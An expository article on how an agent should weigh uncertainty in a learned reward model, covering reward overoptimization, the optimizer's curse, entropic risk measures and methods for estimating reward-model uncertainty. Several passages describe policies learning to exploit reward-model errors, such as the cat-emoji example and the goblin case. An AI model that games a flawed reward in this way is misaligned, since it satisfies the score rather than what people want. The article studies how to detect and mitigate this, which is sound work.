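# How risk-averse an agent should be about its own uncertain reward model

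## Learned rewards, uncertainty and risk aversion

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to what an AI system does, such as an answer it writes or an action it takes. Developers use one where no formula for success exists. For example, people (or another AI system) can say which of two essays they prefer, even though no program can check whether an essay is helpful. A model can learn to predict these judgments if it is given enough of them. Developers then train the system, or choose among its outputs, to raise the predicted score. When the judgments come from people and the training is reinforcement learning, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

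A reward model's scores are estimates from limited data. Some are based on thousands of similar comparisons and others on almost none, but the usual reward model outputs a single number either way. An agent can use those numbers as they are, or it can lower the uncertain ones. Other fields have long made similar adjustments. An insurer charges more than the average claim because claims are uncertain, and since the 1970s control engineers have designed controllers with somewhat worse average performance but less variation. In both fields, a single risk parameter can set the strength of the aversion. The question is what value it should have when the reward itself is uncertain.

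### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y to a fixed prompt. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

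Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from people's judgments. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, describes the procedure. Developers collect prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust the model to minimize the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the judgment people actually made. A pair has a loss of about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred response three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points lower.

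The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. The size of a point does have meaning, at least when the labels carry realistic noise, because a one-point gap means that judges prefer the higher-scored option 73% of the time.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score, without further training. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the output with ordinary sampling. The standard formula for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 8 for N = 8,192, so sampling 512 times as many responses increases the divergence only about fourfold.

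Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, meaning the system's rule for choosing outputs. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy it started from, and β is the KL coefficient. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1, a two-point lead multiplies a response's odds by about 7. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by about 55. A small β therefore means hard optimization.

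### The rise and fall of the true reward

Optimizing hard against an imperfect score tends to improve true performance at first and then make it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth, which is why researchers call it the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimized against the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

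Under best-of-N, the gold reward followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fitted it on runs up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(a − b ln d).

In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this could depend heavily on training settings. The penalty may not have helped because it applies at the same rate to every departure from the reference policy, whether the reward model has seen a lot of similar data or none.

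More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well and also implies rapidly diminishing returns. The paper's theory bounds the gain from optimization by the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the amount of data. Once the data term is the smaller one, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm.

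The gold reward falls, rather than levelling off, when the reward model's errors are largest among the responses that optimization favours. Random error alone does not explain the fall. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking high scores then partly picks for noise, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of true reward on average. As Gao and colleagues note, a model like this still predicts a true reward that keeps rising. A constant error does even less harm, since it leaves the ranking of responses intact. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this point to argue that the rise and fall is one possible pattern among several.

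There is good reason to expect errors in a reward model where its training data are thin. In a LessWrong summary of a 2025 conference paper, Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to score harmful answers low, but mistakenly scores them high when a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers hardly ever occur in the training data, so the mistake barely raises the training loss, but a policy that maximizes the score can still learn to produce them. This is a worst-case argument and gives no estimate of how often this happens.

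The same divergence appears when a language model grades answers directly against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and regularly regraded its answers with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. They point out that a fixed bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

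OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found a cause in a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to responses without the personality. The mentions were harmless, but nobody had asked for them. Penalizing uncertain scores would have helped only if the estimated uncertainty had been high for outputs that mentioned goblins, and it might not have been, because the error was so consistent.

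### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the environment

An outcome can be unpredictable for two reasons. One is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which further study does not reduce. The flip of a fair coin is an example. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and here means uncertainty about what the true reward is. A reward model's uncertainty about an unusual response is epistemic because more comparisons would reduce it.

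*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) shows how an agent can be averse to uncertainty about which hypothesis is true without being averse to randomness in outcomes. Suppose one machine pays 0 or 2 on each toss of a fair coin, and another pays the same amount every time, which is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Both have an expected payout of 1. A risk-averse agent that applies its aversion to the payout itself values both machines equally, at less than 1. If it instead calculates the average payout under each hypothesis and applies its aversion only across hypotheses, it values the coin machine at 1 and the unknown machine at less than 1.

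The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to separate for a language model that writes a single answer. The only randomness from one word to the next is the model's own sampling, so, as Hahami and colleagues observe, the uncertain quantity is the reward. An agent that browses the web or runs experiments faces both randomness in its environment and uncertainty about the reward.

To be averse to reward uncertainty, an agent needs a posterior rather than a single score. The posterior is a probability distribution over a response's possible true rewards, given the training data. A common substitute is an ensemble of separately trained reward models, with their disagreement used as a measure of uncertainty.

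### The entropic certainty equivalent

An agent with a posterior still needs one number per response to rank the responses. One such number is the certainty equivalent, the sure reward that the agent judges exactly as good as the uncertain one. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the example of a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Its average payout is 50, but most people would rather have 50 for certain, so their certainty equivalent for the lottery is less than 50.

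The version most common in sequential decision-making uses an exponential utility function and goes back to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson:

CE(r) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αr)]

The average runs over the posterior, and α is the risk parameter. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. The lottery is worth about 32 with α = 0.001 and about 5 with α = 0.01. Its value approaches the plain average as α shrinks to zero and the worst possible outcome as α grows.

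Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every certainty equivalent, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the agent's choices. But the scale matters, because if every reward is doubled, α must be halved to keep the choices the same.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² the formula becomes very simple. The average of exp(−αr) is an integral whose exponent is −αr − (r − μ)²/2σ². Completing the square turns that exponent into

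−(r − μ + ασ²)²/2σ² − αμ + α²σ²/2

The squared term describes another normal curve with the same variance, which integrates to one. What remains is E[exp(−αr)] = exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/α gives

CE = μ − (α/2)σ²

The agent subtracts half of α times the variance from the mean. For other distributions this is only an approximation, which is accurate when α is small.

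If α = 0.25, a response with mean reward 1 and variance 4 has a certainty equivalent of 1 − 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. A response with mean reward 0.8 and variance 0.4 has a certainty equivalent of 0.8 − 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.75. An agent that ignored uncertainty would pick the first response, while a risk-averse agent with this α would pick the second.

Hahami and colleagues reach the same formula by imagining an adversary who may replace the posterior with any less favourable distribution, but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. In the example, β is 4. The adversary's best move is to shift the mean from 1 to 0, which gives a KL divergence of 0.125 and a penalty of 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Adding this penalty to the new mean again gives 0.5. On this reading, α represents distrust of the posterior, because a larger α lowers the adversary's penalty for distorting it.

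### Notation

Papers write the same parameter in several ways, with conflicting signs. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, follow a tradition in control theory where a negative θ means risk aversion. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026), also a control paper, uses a positive θ for risk aversion. Both papers work with costs, where larger is worse. Copying θ = −0.5 from the first paper to the second would turn a cautious controller into a risk-seeking one.

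| Where it appears | Expression | Averse when | α equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary form, Hahami and colleagues | −β ln E[exp(−r/β)] | β > 0 (smaller is more averse) | 1/β |
| Variance weight | mean − λ × variance | λ > 0 | 2λ |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γr)] | γ > 0 | γ |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | (1/β) ln E[exp(βr)] | β < 0 | −β |
| Smith and Chapman, costs Z | (−2/θ) ln E[exp(−θZ/2)] | θ < 0 | −θ/2 |
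| *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, costs C | (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)] | θ > 0 | θ |

The letter β also stands for the KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues set the two quantities equal for simplicity, but note that they play distinct roles and need not be equal. If they are equal, a KL coefficient of 0.05 implies α = 20, and the response with mean 1 and variance 4 would be worth −39.

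The formula doesn't rule out that value or any other. Of the two responses compared above, the uncertain one is favoured when α is below 1/9 and the dull one when α is above it. This leaves the question of which α an agent should use and why, with zero among the candidates.

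## Deciding whether an agent should be risk-averse about its reward at all

The simplest value for the risk parameter is zero, and the argument for it is strong. Suppose an agent's posterior is correct and its reward measures what matters on a linear scale, so that an even chance of 0 or 2 points is as good as 1 point for certain. Then the agent should choose the action with the highest mean reward under its posterior and ignore the spread.

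### The case for ignoring the spread

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write a policy's expected return as a sum over situations s and actions a. Each term multiplies the reward R(s,a) by u(s,a), the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that situation, with later steps discounted. An agent that is unsure about R averages over its posterior:

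E[Σ u(s,a) R(s,a)] = Σ u(s,a) E[R(s,a)]

The factor u comes out of the average because it depends on the policy and the environment, not on the reward. The right-hand side is the return the policy would earn if the mean reward were the true one, so it doesn't depend on the variance. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty doesn't contain the reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a paper on robots whose designers write a separate reward for each environment, plans with the posterior mean for this reason, but notes that doing so disregards the uncertainty.

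Under these assumptions, risk aversion lowers the agent's average reward and brings no benefit. In the earlier example, the agent with α = 0.25 picks the response with mean 0.8 over the one with mean 1, so it loses 0.2 points on average every time it faces that choice.

The algebra also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If it can learn, its later actions will depend on the true reward, and u can no longer be factored out of the average. Uncertainty then gives even a risk-neutral agent a reason to investigate. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis make the same point about unknown environments, where the best policy must account for the expected gain in information.

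### The optimizer's curse

One reason to distrust a high score is that it is the highest of many. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With equally good options and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average for three options and 1.54 for ten. An integral in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives about 2.5 for 100 options.

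This error is large for best-of-N. If 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the winner scores 2.5 points above the average response. By the Bradley–Terry formula, judges should prefer the winner to an average response 92% of the time, but they will prefer it only half the time.

In the proof, i is the option with the highest estimate and j is the option that is truly best. The estimate of i is at least as high as that of j, and the true value of i is at most that of j, so i is overestimated by at least as much as j. The overestimate of j averages zero because j doesn't depend on the estimates, so the overestimate of i averages at least zero.

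The effect is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overestimate for three options at 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. The effect is also weaker when the options share their errors. Suppose two equally good options have estimates that are each off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high by 1 three times in four and too low by 1 otherwise, so it is too high by 0.5 on average. If both options always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero.

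Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by posterior means instead of raw estimates. When true values and errors are both normal, the posterior mean is

m + w(V − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where V is the estimate, m is the average true value, τ² is the variance of true values and σ² is the variance of the error. This shrinks each estimate toward the average. If all the errors have the same variance, w is the same for every option and the ranking stays as it was. Only the expectations change. If the errors differ in size, the ranking can change too.

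A comment under the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label, 50. Nine others have labels distorted by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The naive choice is the box marked 60. But the nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so the contents of the nine boxes can hardly differ. Using the difference of about 5 as τ² gives w = 0.07, which shrinks the estimate for the box marked 60 to 49.4, less than 50. All nine boxes in fact held 45 coins, so the box marked 50 was the better choice, and correcting for noise was enough to identify it without any risk aversion.

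Ben-Haim raises the natural objection of where the prior comes from, and estimating τ² from the options themselves partly answers it. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical modelling. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that Smith and Winkler's paper uses it, as does one the blogger co-wrote a year later. The approach works best with many similar options. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post about choosing what to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic where the uncertainty is large and poorly understood.

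Shrinkage and pessimism are easy to confuse because both lower a high, uncertain score. But shrinkage raises low scores, such as the box marked 36, which moves to about 48, while a risk-averse agent marks down every uncertain option, including those that already look bad. An agent that applies a penalty to raw scores may be getting some of the benefit of shrinkage by accident.

### When the score understates disasters

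The linearity argument holds only if a loss of ten points is ten times as bad as a loss of one. Learning scores from comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because the scores measure how consistently judges prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. Suppose judges prefer a good answer to a clumsy one 99% of the time, and to a dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The clumsy answer then scores 4.6 points below the good one, and the dangerous answer 6.9 points below it. The second gap is only 1.5 times as large as the first, though the harm could be thousands of times greater.

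Risk aversion can make up for this. Ranking options by the entropic certainty equivalent is the same as maximizing the average of −exp(−αr). Under this utility, each further point lost counts e^α times as much as the point before. With α = 0.25, each point counts 28% more than the last. Setting α from a KL coefficient of 0.05 gives α = 20, which makes each point count about 485 million times as much as the last, and few people who choose that coefficient can have intended so much risk aversion.

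Whether to be risk-averse depends on what each unit of reward is worth, as an investment example from *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) shows. One asset has a normally distributed return with mean 4 and standard deviation 6. Another has a mean of 3 and never returns less than 1. The paper's risk-neutral algorithm chose the first, and its risk-averse algorithm, with α = 0.9, chose the second. Someone who values every unit of money equally should choose the first asset too, but someone who would be ruined by a loss should not, since it loses money about a quarter of the time.

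Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that detects an unknown object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. They argue that the car should be more cautious. That seems right, but a complete reward function would already account for the difference. If the reward for a collision is low enough, even a small chance of one lowers the expected reward of driving on enough that a risk-neutral car would brake. The car needs risk aversion only if its reward model understates how bad collisions are.

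If large losses are worse than the reward reflects, the agent should be averse to risk from chance in the environment as well as from uncertainty about the reward. Rescaling the reward to reflect the harm is a more direct fix. Where nobody knows the right scale, some risk aversion may still protect against large losses while giving up little on average. Brown and colleagues modelled a factory deciding whether to replace machine parts, where neglecting an old machine usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. A planner using the mean reward never replaced anything. Planners with some risk aversion did much better in the worst 1% of cases and only slightly worse on average.

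### When the posterior may be wrong

An agent's posterior comes from a model with its own assumptions, and it can be too confident. Planning against the adversary introduced earlier, who distorts the posterior at a KL cost, is a protection against this. For any posterior p,

−(1/α) ln E[exp(−αr)] = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + (1/α) KL(Q ‖ p) }

Here Q is the distribution that the adversary puts in place of p.

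To see why, let Z stand for E[exp(−αr)] under p, and define Q* as p · exp(−αr)/Z, which is p with extra weight on low rewards. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q ‖ Q*) = KL(Q ‖ p) + α E_Q[r] + ln Z

Dividing by α and rearranging turns the adversary's total into (1/α) KL(Q ‖ Q*) − (1/α) ln Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary minimizes this total by choosing Q*. The minimum is −(1/α) ln Z, the certainty equivalent.

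Hahami and colleagues illustrate how the adversary reweights reward models with an example of ten models, eight of which score a suspect response high and two of which score it low. Suppose the scores are 2 and −2, for a mean of 1.2. With α = 0.25, the adversary raises the weight on the two models that score it low from 20% to 40%, and the response's value falls to 0.82. With α = 1, the weight rises to 93% and the value falls to −0.46.

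The adversary can reweight the possibilities but cannot add new ones. If all ten reward models score the response 2 because they share a mistake, the certainty equivalent is 2 for every α. With a normal posterior, every reward is possible in principle, but the adversary lowers the mean by only α times the variance. Risk aversion therefore gives an agent little protection when its posterior is overconfident, which is when the agent needs it most.

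The identity also gives no reason to expect unfavourable errors. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule with the opposite sign. They introduce an event called "optimality", whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β), and average that probability over the uncertain reward. Because the exponential curves upward, uncertainty raises the score. With β = 4, the earlier response with mean 1 and variance 4 scores 1.5 under this rule instead of 0.5. Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward can therefore support optimism, neutrality or pessimism, depending on what the agent is maximizing.

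The case for pessimism has to rest on how the agent picks its outputs. An agent that searches widely for high scores will find outputs whose scores are too high. A correct posterior already accounts for this, because its means stay accurate however the agent chooses. If the posterior is incorrect, its means can be too high for the outputs the agent picks, and a harder search finds more of these errors. Assuming an adversary is a crude way to model that search.

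### Aversion to unknown probabilities

People often avoid unknown odds even when they have no particular reason to think them bad. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic examples in 1961, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the extensive experiments that followed. In one version, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite.

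*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave a rule that does fit. The decision-maker keeps a set of possible probability distributions and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff in the set. If the prize is 10 and any split of red and yellow is possible, the bet on black is worth 3.33 and the bet on red is worth 0. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth 6.67, and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 3.33.

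Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005. The agent assigns a weight to each possible distribution, calculates the expected payoff under each one, applies a concave function to these expected payoffs, and takes the weighted average of the results. If the function is −exp(−αx), this ranks options the same way as the entropic certainty equivalent across hypotheses. The kind of agent Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe is ambiguity-averse in this sense, because it is averse to uncertainty about which hypothesis is true but not to coin flips.

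Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such preferences are not rational. Suppose a bettor who follows the worst-case rule can pay 3 before the draw to win 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor must choose between black and red, again for a prize of 10. A bettor who didn't pay plans to choose black, worth 3.33 against 0 for red. A bettor who paid will hold a bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", and plans to choose red, because 6.67 − 3 is more than 3.33 − 3. If both keep to their plans when they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they choose differently because of money already spent, even though they face the same choice with the same information. If the bettor who paid can instead reconsider after learning this, the worst-case rule favours black. A bettor who foresees this change may prefer not to learn whether the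 ball is yellow.

They explain ambiguity aversion as a sensible habit applied in the wrong setting. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet may know more about the odds or be able to influence them, so caution makes sense, but a laboratory urn involves no such opponent. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of subjects who correctly combined the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who did not were averse to it. Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that Ellsberg's urns are too narrow an example to settle what a reasonable agent might want. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the Bayesian approach does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

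A dislike of unknown odds is, by itself, a weak reason for pessimism about a learned reward. Developers choose the agent's attitude to risk, and they need not copy a human taste that may lead it to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's exception is more relevant. Optimization moves a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, so relying on the model's scores is a little like accepting bets from someone who knows the odds better, even though nobody intends to deceive.

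### A reward that leaves something out

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training maps contain none. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, to which her reward assigns an arbitrary value.

Their method treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces on the training maps, judged by her true standards. Those maps contain no lava, so she was equally likely to write what she did whether her true reward punishes lava or ignores it. The posterior for lava is therefore the same as the prior, while the posterior for dirt and grass is much narrower.

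Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes 10 steps. Lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, each with probability one third.

| Planner | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | −6 | −10 | Crosses |
| Entropic, α = 0.1 | −9.1 | −10 | Crosses |
| Entropic, α = 0.2 | −11.2 | −10 | Goes round |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 | Goes round |

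The switch happens at α ≈ 0.14. But the risk-neutral robot crosses only because unknown terrain is no worse than neutral on average under its prior. If the prior instead made unfamiliar terrain usually harmful, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three values, the direct route would have a mean of −11 and the risk-neutral robot would also go round. A realistic prior can therefore produce much of the caution that people want from risk aversion.

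Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot with a worst-case planner on a test map that was 5% lava. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even when it had only 50 raw features and no direct indicator for lava. It struggled more when a classifier first had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion, though, because the robot both inferred a posterior and planned pessimistically, while the baseline did neither. Testing a robot with the posterior and a risk-neutral planner would have separated the two effects.

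The experiments also showed that a cautious robot's choice can depend on the reference point, the behaviour whose reward is set to zero. Suppose option A is better than option B by 3 points under one hypothesis and worse by 1 point under another. If B is set to zero under both, A's worst case is −1 and the cautious robot picks B. If A is set to zero under both, B's worst case is −3 and the robot picks A. A risk-neutral robot that finds the hypotheses equally likely picks A either way. Adding the same constant under every hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, but reward models trained on comparisons between responses each have their own arbitrary zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average behaviour on the training map to zero, and they expect the right reference point to vary by situation.

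Brown and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a grid of white and red cells, where a demonstrator had stayed on the white cells. Their most risk-averse planner took a shortcut through a red cell when it used absolute returns, because white cells might carry a penalty too. When it used returns relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells completely.

Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the robot to make better use of the posterior by asking the designer questions. In the example with equal probabilities, a robot that knew the value of lava would earn −10, −6 or +4, averaging −4. That is 2 points better than crossing blindly and 6 better than always going round. Even a risk-neutral robot should therefore ask if doing so reduces its reward by no more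 than 2 points.

### A test for the case at hand

The reward's units are the easiest thing to check because the check needs no new data. A designer can pick two outcomes with very different scores and ask whether a gamble with a known 50% chance of each is as good as a certain outcome scored halfway between them. If a sensible person would refuse the gamble, the score understates how bad the worse outcome is. The remedy is to rescale the score or to make the agent equally averse to risk from chance and from uncertainty about the reward.

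Testing the posterior takes fresh judgments, and these must be of outputs the agent has selected, since ordinary outputs may reveal nothing wrong. Shrink the scores first if they are raw estimates. Then group the selected outputs by estimated uncertainty and compare the predicted reward with the judges' verdict in each group:

- If the predictions hold up in every group, the posterior gives no reason for a penalty and α should be zero.
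- If they are too high by about the same amount everywhere, the reward model has a bias that a penalty on uncertainty will not find. It needs better data or a different design.
- If they are too high mainly where the uncertainty is large, pessimism is justified, and the size of the shortfall gives a first idea of how much.

An agent that can ask someone before it acts should weigh the burden of asking against the value of the answer, as in the lava example. If the only remaining concern is that the odds are unknown, and nothing in the agent's search or environment skews them against it, the posterior mean is still the best basis for its decision.

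## Measuring how uncertain the reward model is

Penalizing uncertainty requires an estimate of it for every response. Researchers get this estimate in four main ways, which differ greatly in the resources they require. They also measure different things, some of which have little to do with whether the reward model's score is wrong.

### Ensembles

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure the variance of their scores. The members have to differ, or their scores would always agree. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network. They also randomly weighted each comparison 2 or 0 for each member, so that each member learned from a different half of the data. The ensemble's uncertainty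 was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared one pretrained model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the pretraining seed affects reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models also rated a response higher when the model that picked it shared their pretraining seed. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates the uncertainty,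 even when the models are larger.

Few developers can afford to pretrain several large models. Fine-tuning separate copies still takes a lot of memory, since ten reward models with 8 billion parameters each take up about 160 GB at two bytes per parameter. Another option is to keep a single network and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each ensemble member. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this saves memory, but that every adapter still has to score every response during reinforcement learning.

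Running the network once and varying only the final layer, or "head", takes even less compute. Ten linear heads on an embedding of 4,096 numbers add only 40,960 parameters. *RewardUQ* uses small neural networks as heads and penalizes each one for moving far from its random starting point, which keeps them different. It also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the response several times, each time with different random parts of the embedding switched off. Ensemble members that share more of the network need less compute, but their scores can differ in fewer ways.

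### A Bayesian last layer

Most reward models turn a prompt and response into an embedding z, then compute the reward in a final step as a weighted sum θᵀz, where θ is a list of weights. If we treat the embedding as fixed, only θ is uncertain, and we can estimate its uncertainty with a single reward model.

*RewardUQ* gives the calculation. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The Laplace approximation then treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where

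H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons. The embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses are z⁺ and z⁻, and p is the model's probability for the judgment people made. The variance of a new response's reward is

σ² = zᵀH⁻¹z

Suppose the embedding has two features and λ = 1. The training data contain 396 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second, and the model gives each response in a pair about a 50% chance of being preferred. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, so together they raise it from 1 to 100, while the second entry stays at 1. The reward variance is therefore 0.01 for a response with embedding (1, 0) and 1 for a response with embedding (0, 1). The second variance is so much larger because the comparisons contain no information about the second feature,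 which leaves its weight as uncertain as it was before training.

The factor p(1 − p) gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome was predictable. *RewardUQ* omits it to save computation. Because the factor is never more than 1/4, omitting it overstates the information in the data at least fourfold, so where data are plentiful the standard deviation is at most half what it should be. A risk parameter tuned on one version of the formula will therefore not suit the other.

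This method takes very little compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a finished reward model with a head of about 512 parameters, without changing how the model is trained. The compute per response grows with the square of the embedding's length. An embedding of 4,096 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a large network uses to process a single word.

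The main dispute is whether the embedding can be taken as given. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can, because the network learned it from vast amounts of text, whereas the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. Their own variance formula is similar and assumes an infinitely wide network. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the embedding can't be taken as given, since changing the pretraining seed caused more disagreement between reward models than changing the fine-tuning seed. If the network gives a hacked response nearly the same embedding as an ordinary one, the formula will give it a low variance however wrong its score is.

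*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead measures how far the last layer's weights would have to move before a response that scores above its group's average fell below it. The required shift is the response's lead over the average score, divided by the distance between its embedding and the group's average embedding. For a lead of 2, the weights would have to move by 0.2 if that distance were 10, but by 2 if it were 1.

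### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also have two outputs, a mean r and a standard deviation s. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add both to one network as linear heads, so scoring costs almost nothing extra. The probability that judges prefer y to y′ is then

Φ((r(y) − r(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that comparisons alone cannot determine these outputs. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it quadruples the variance that a penalty would use.

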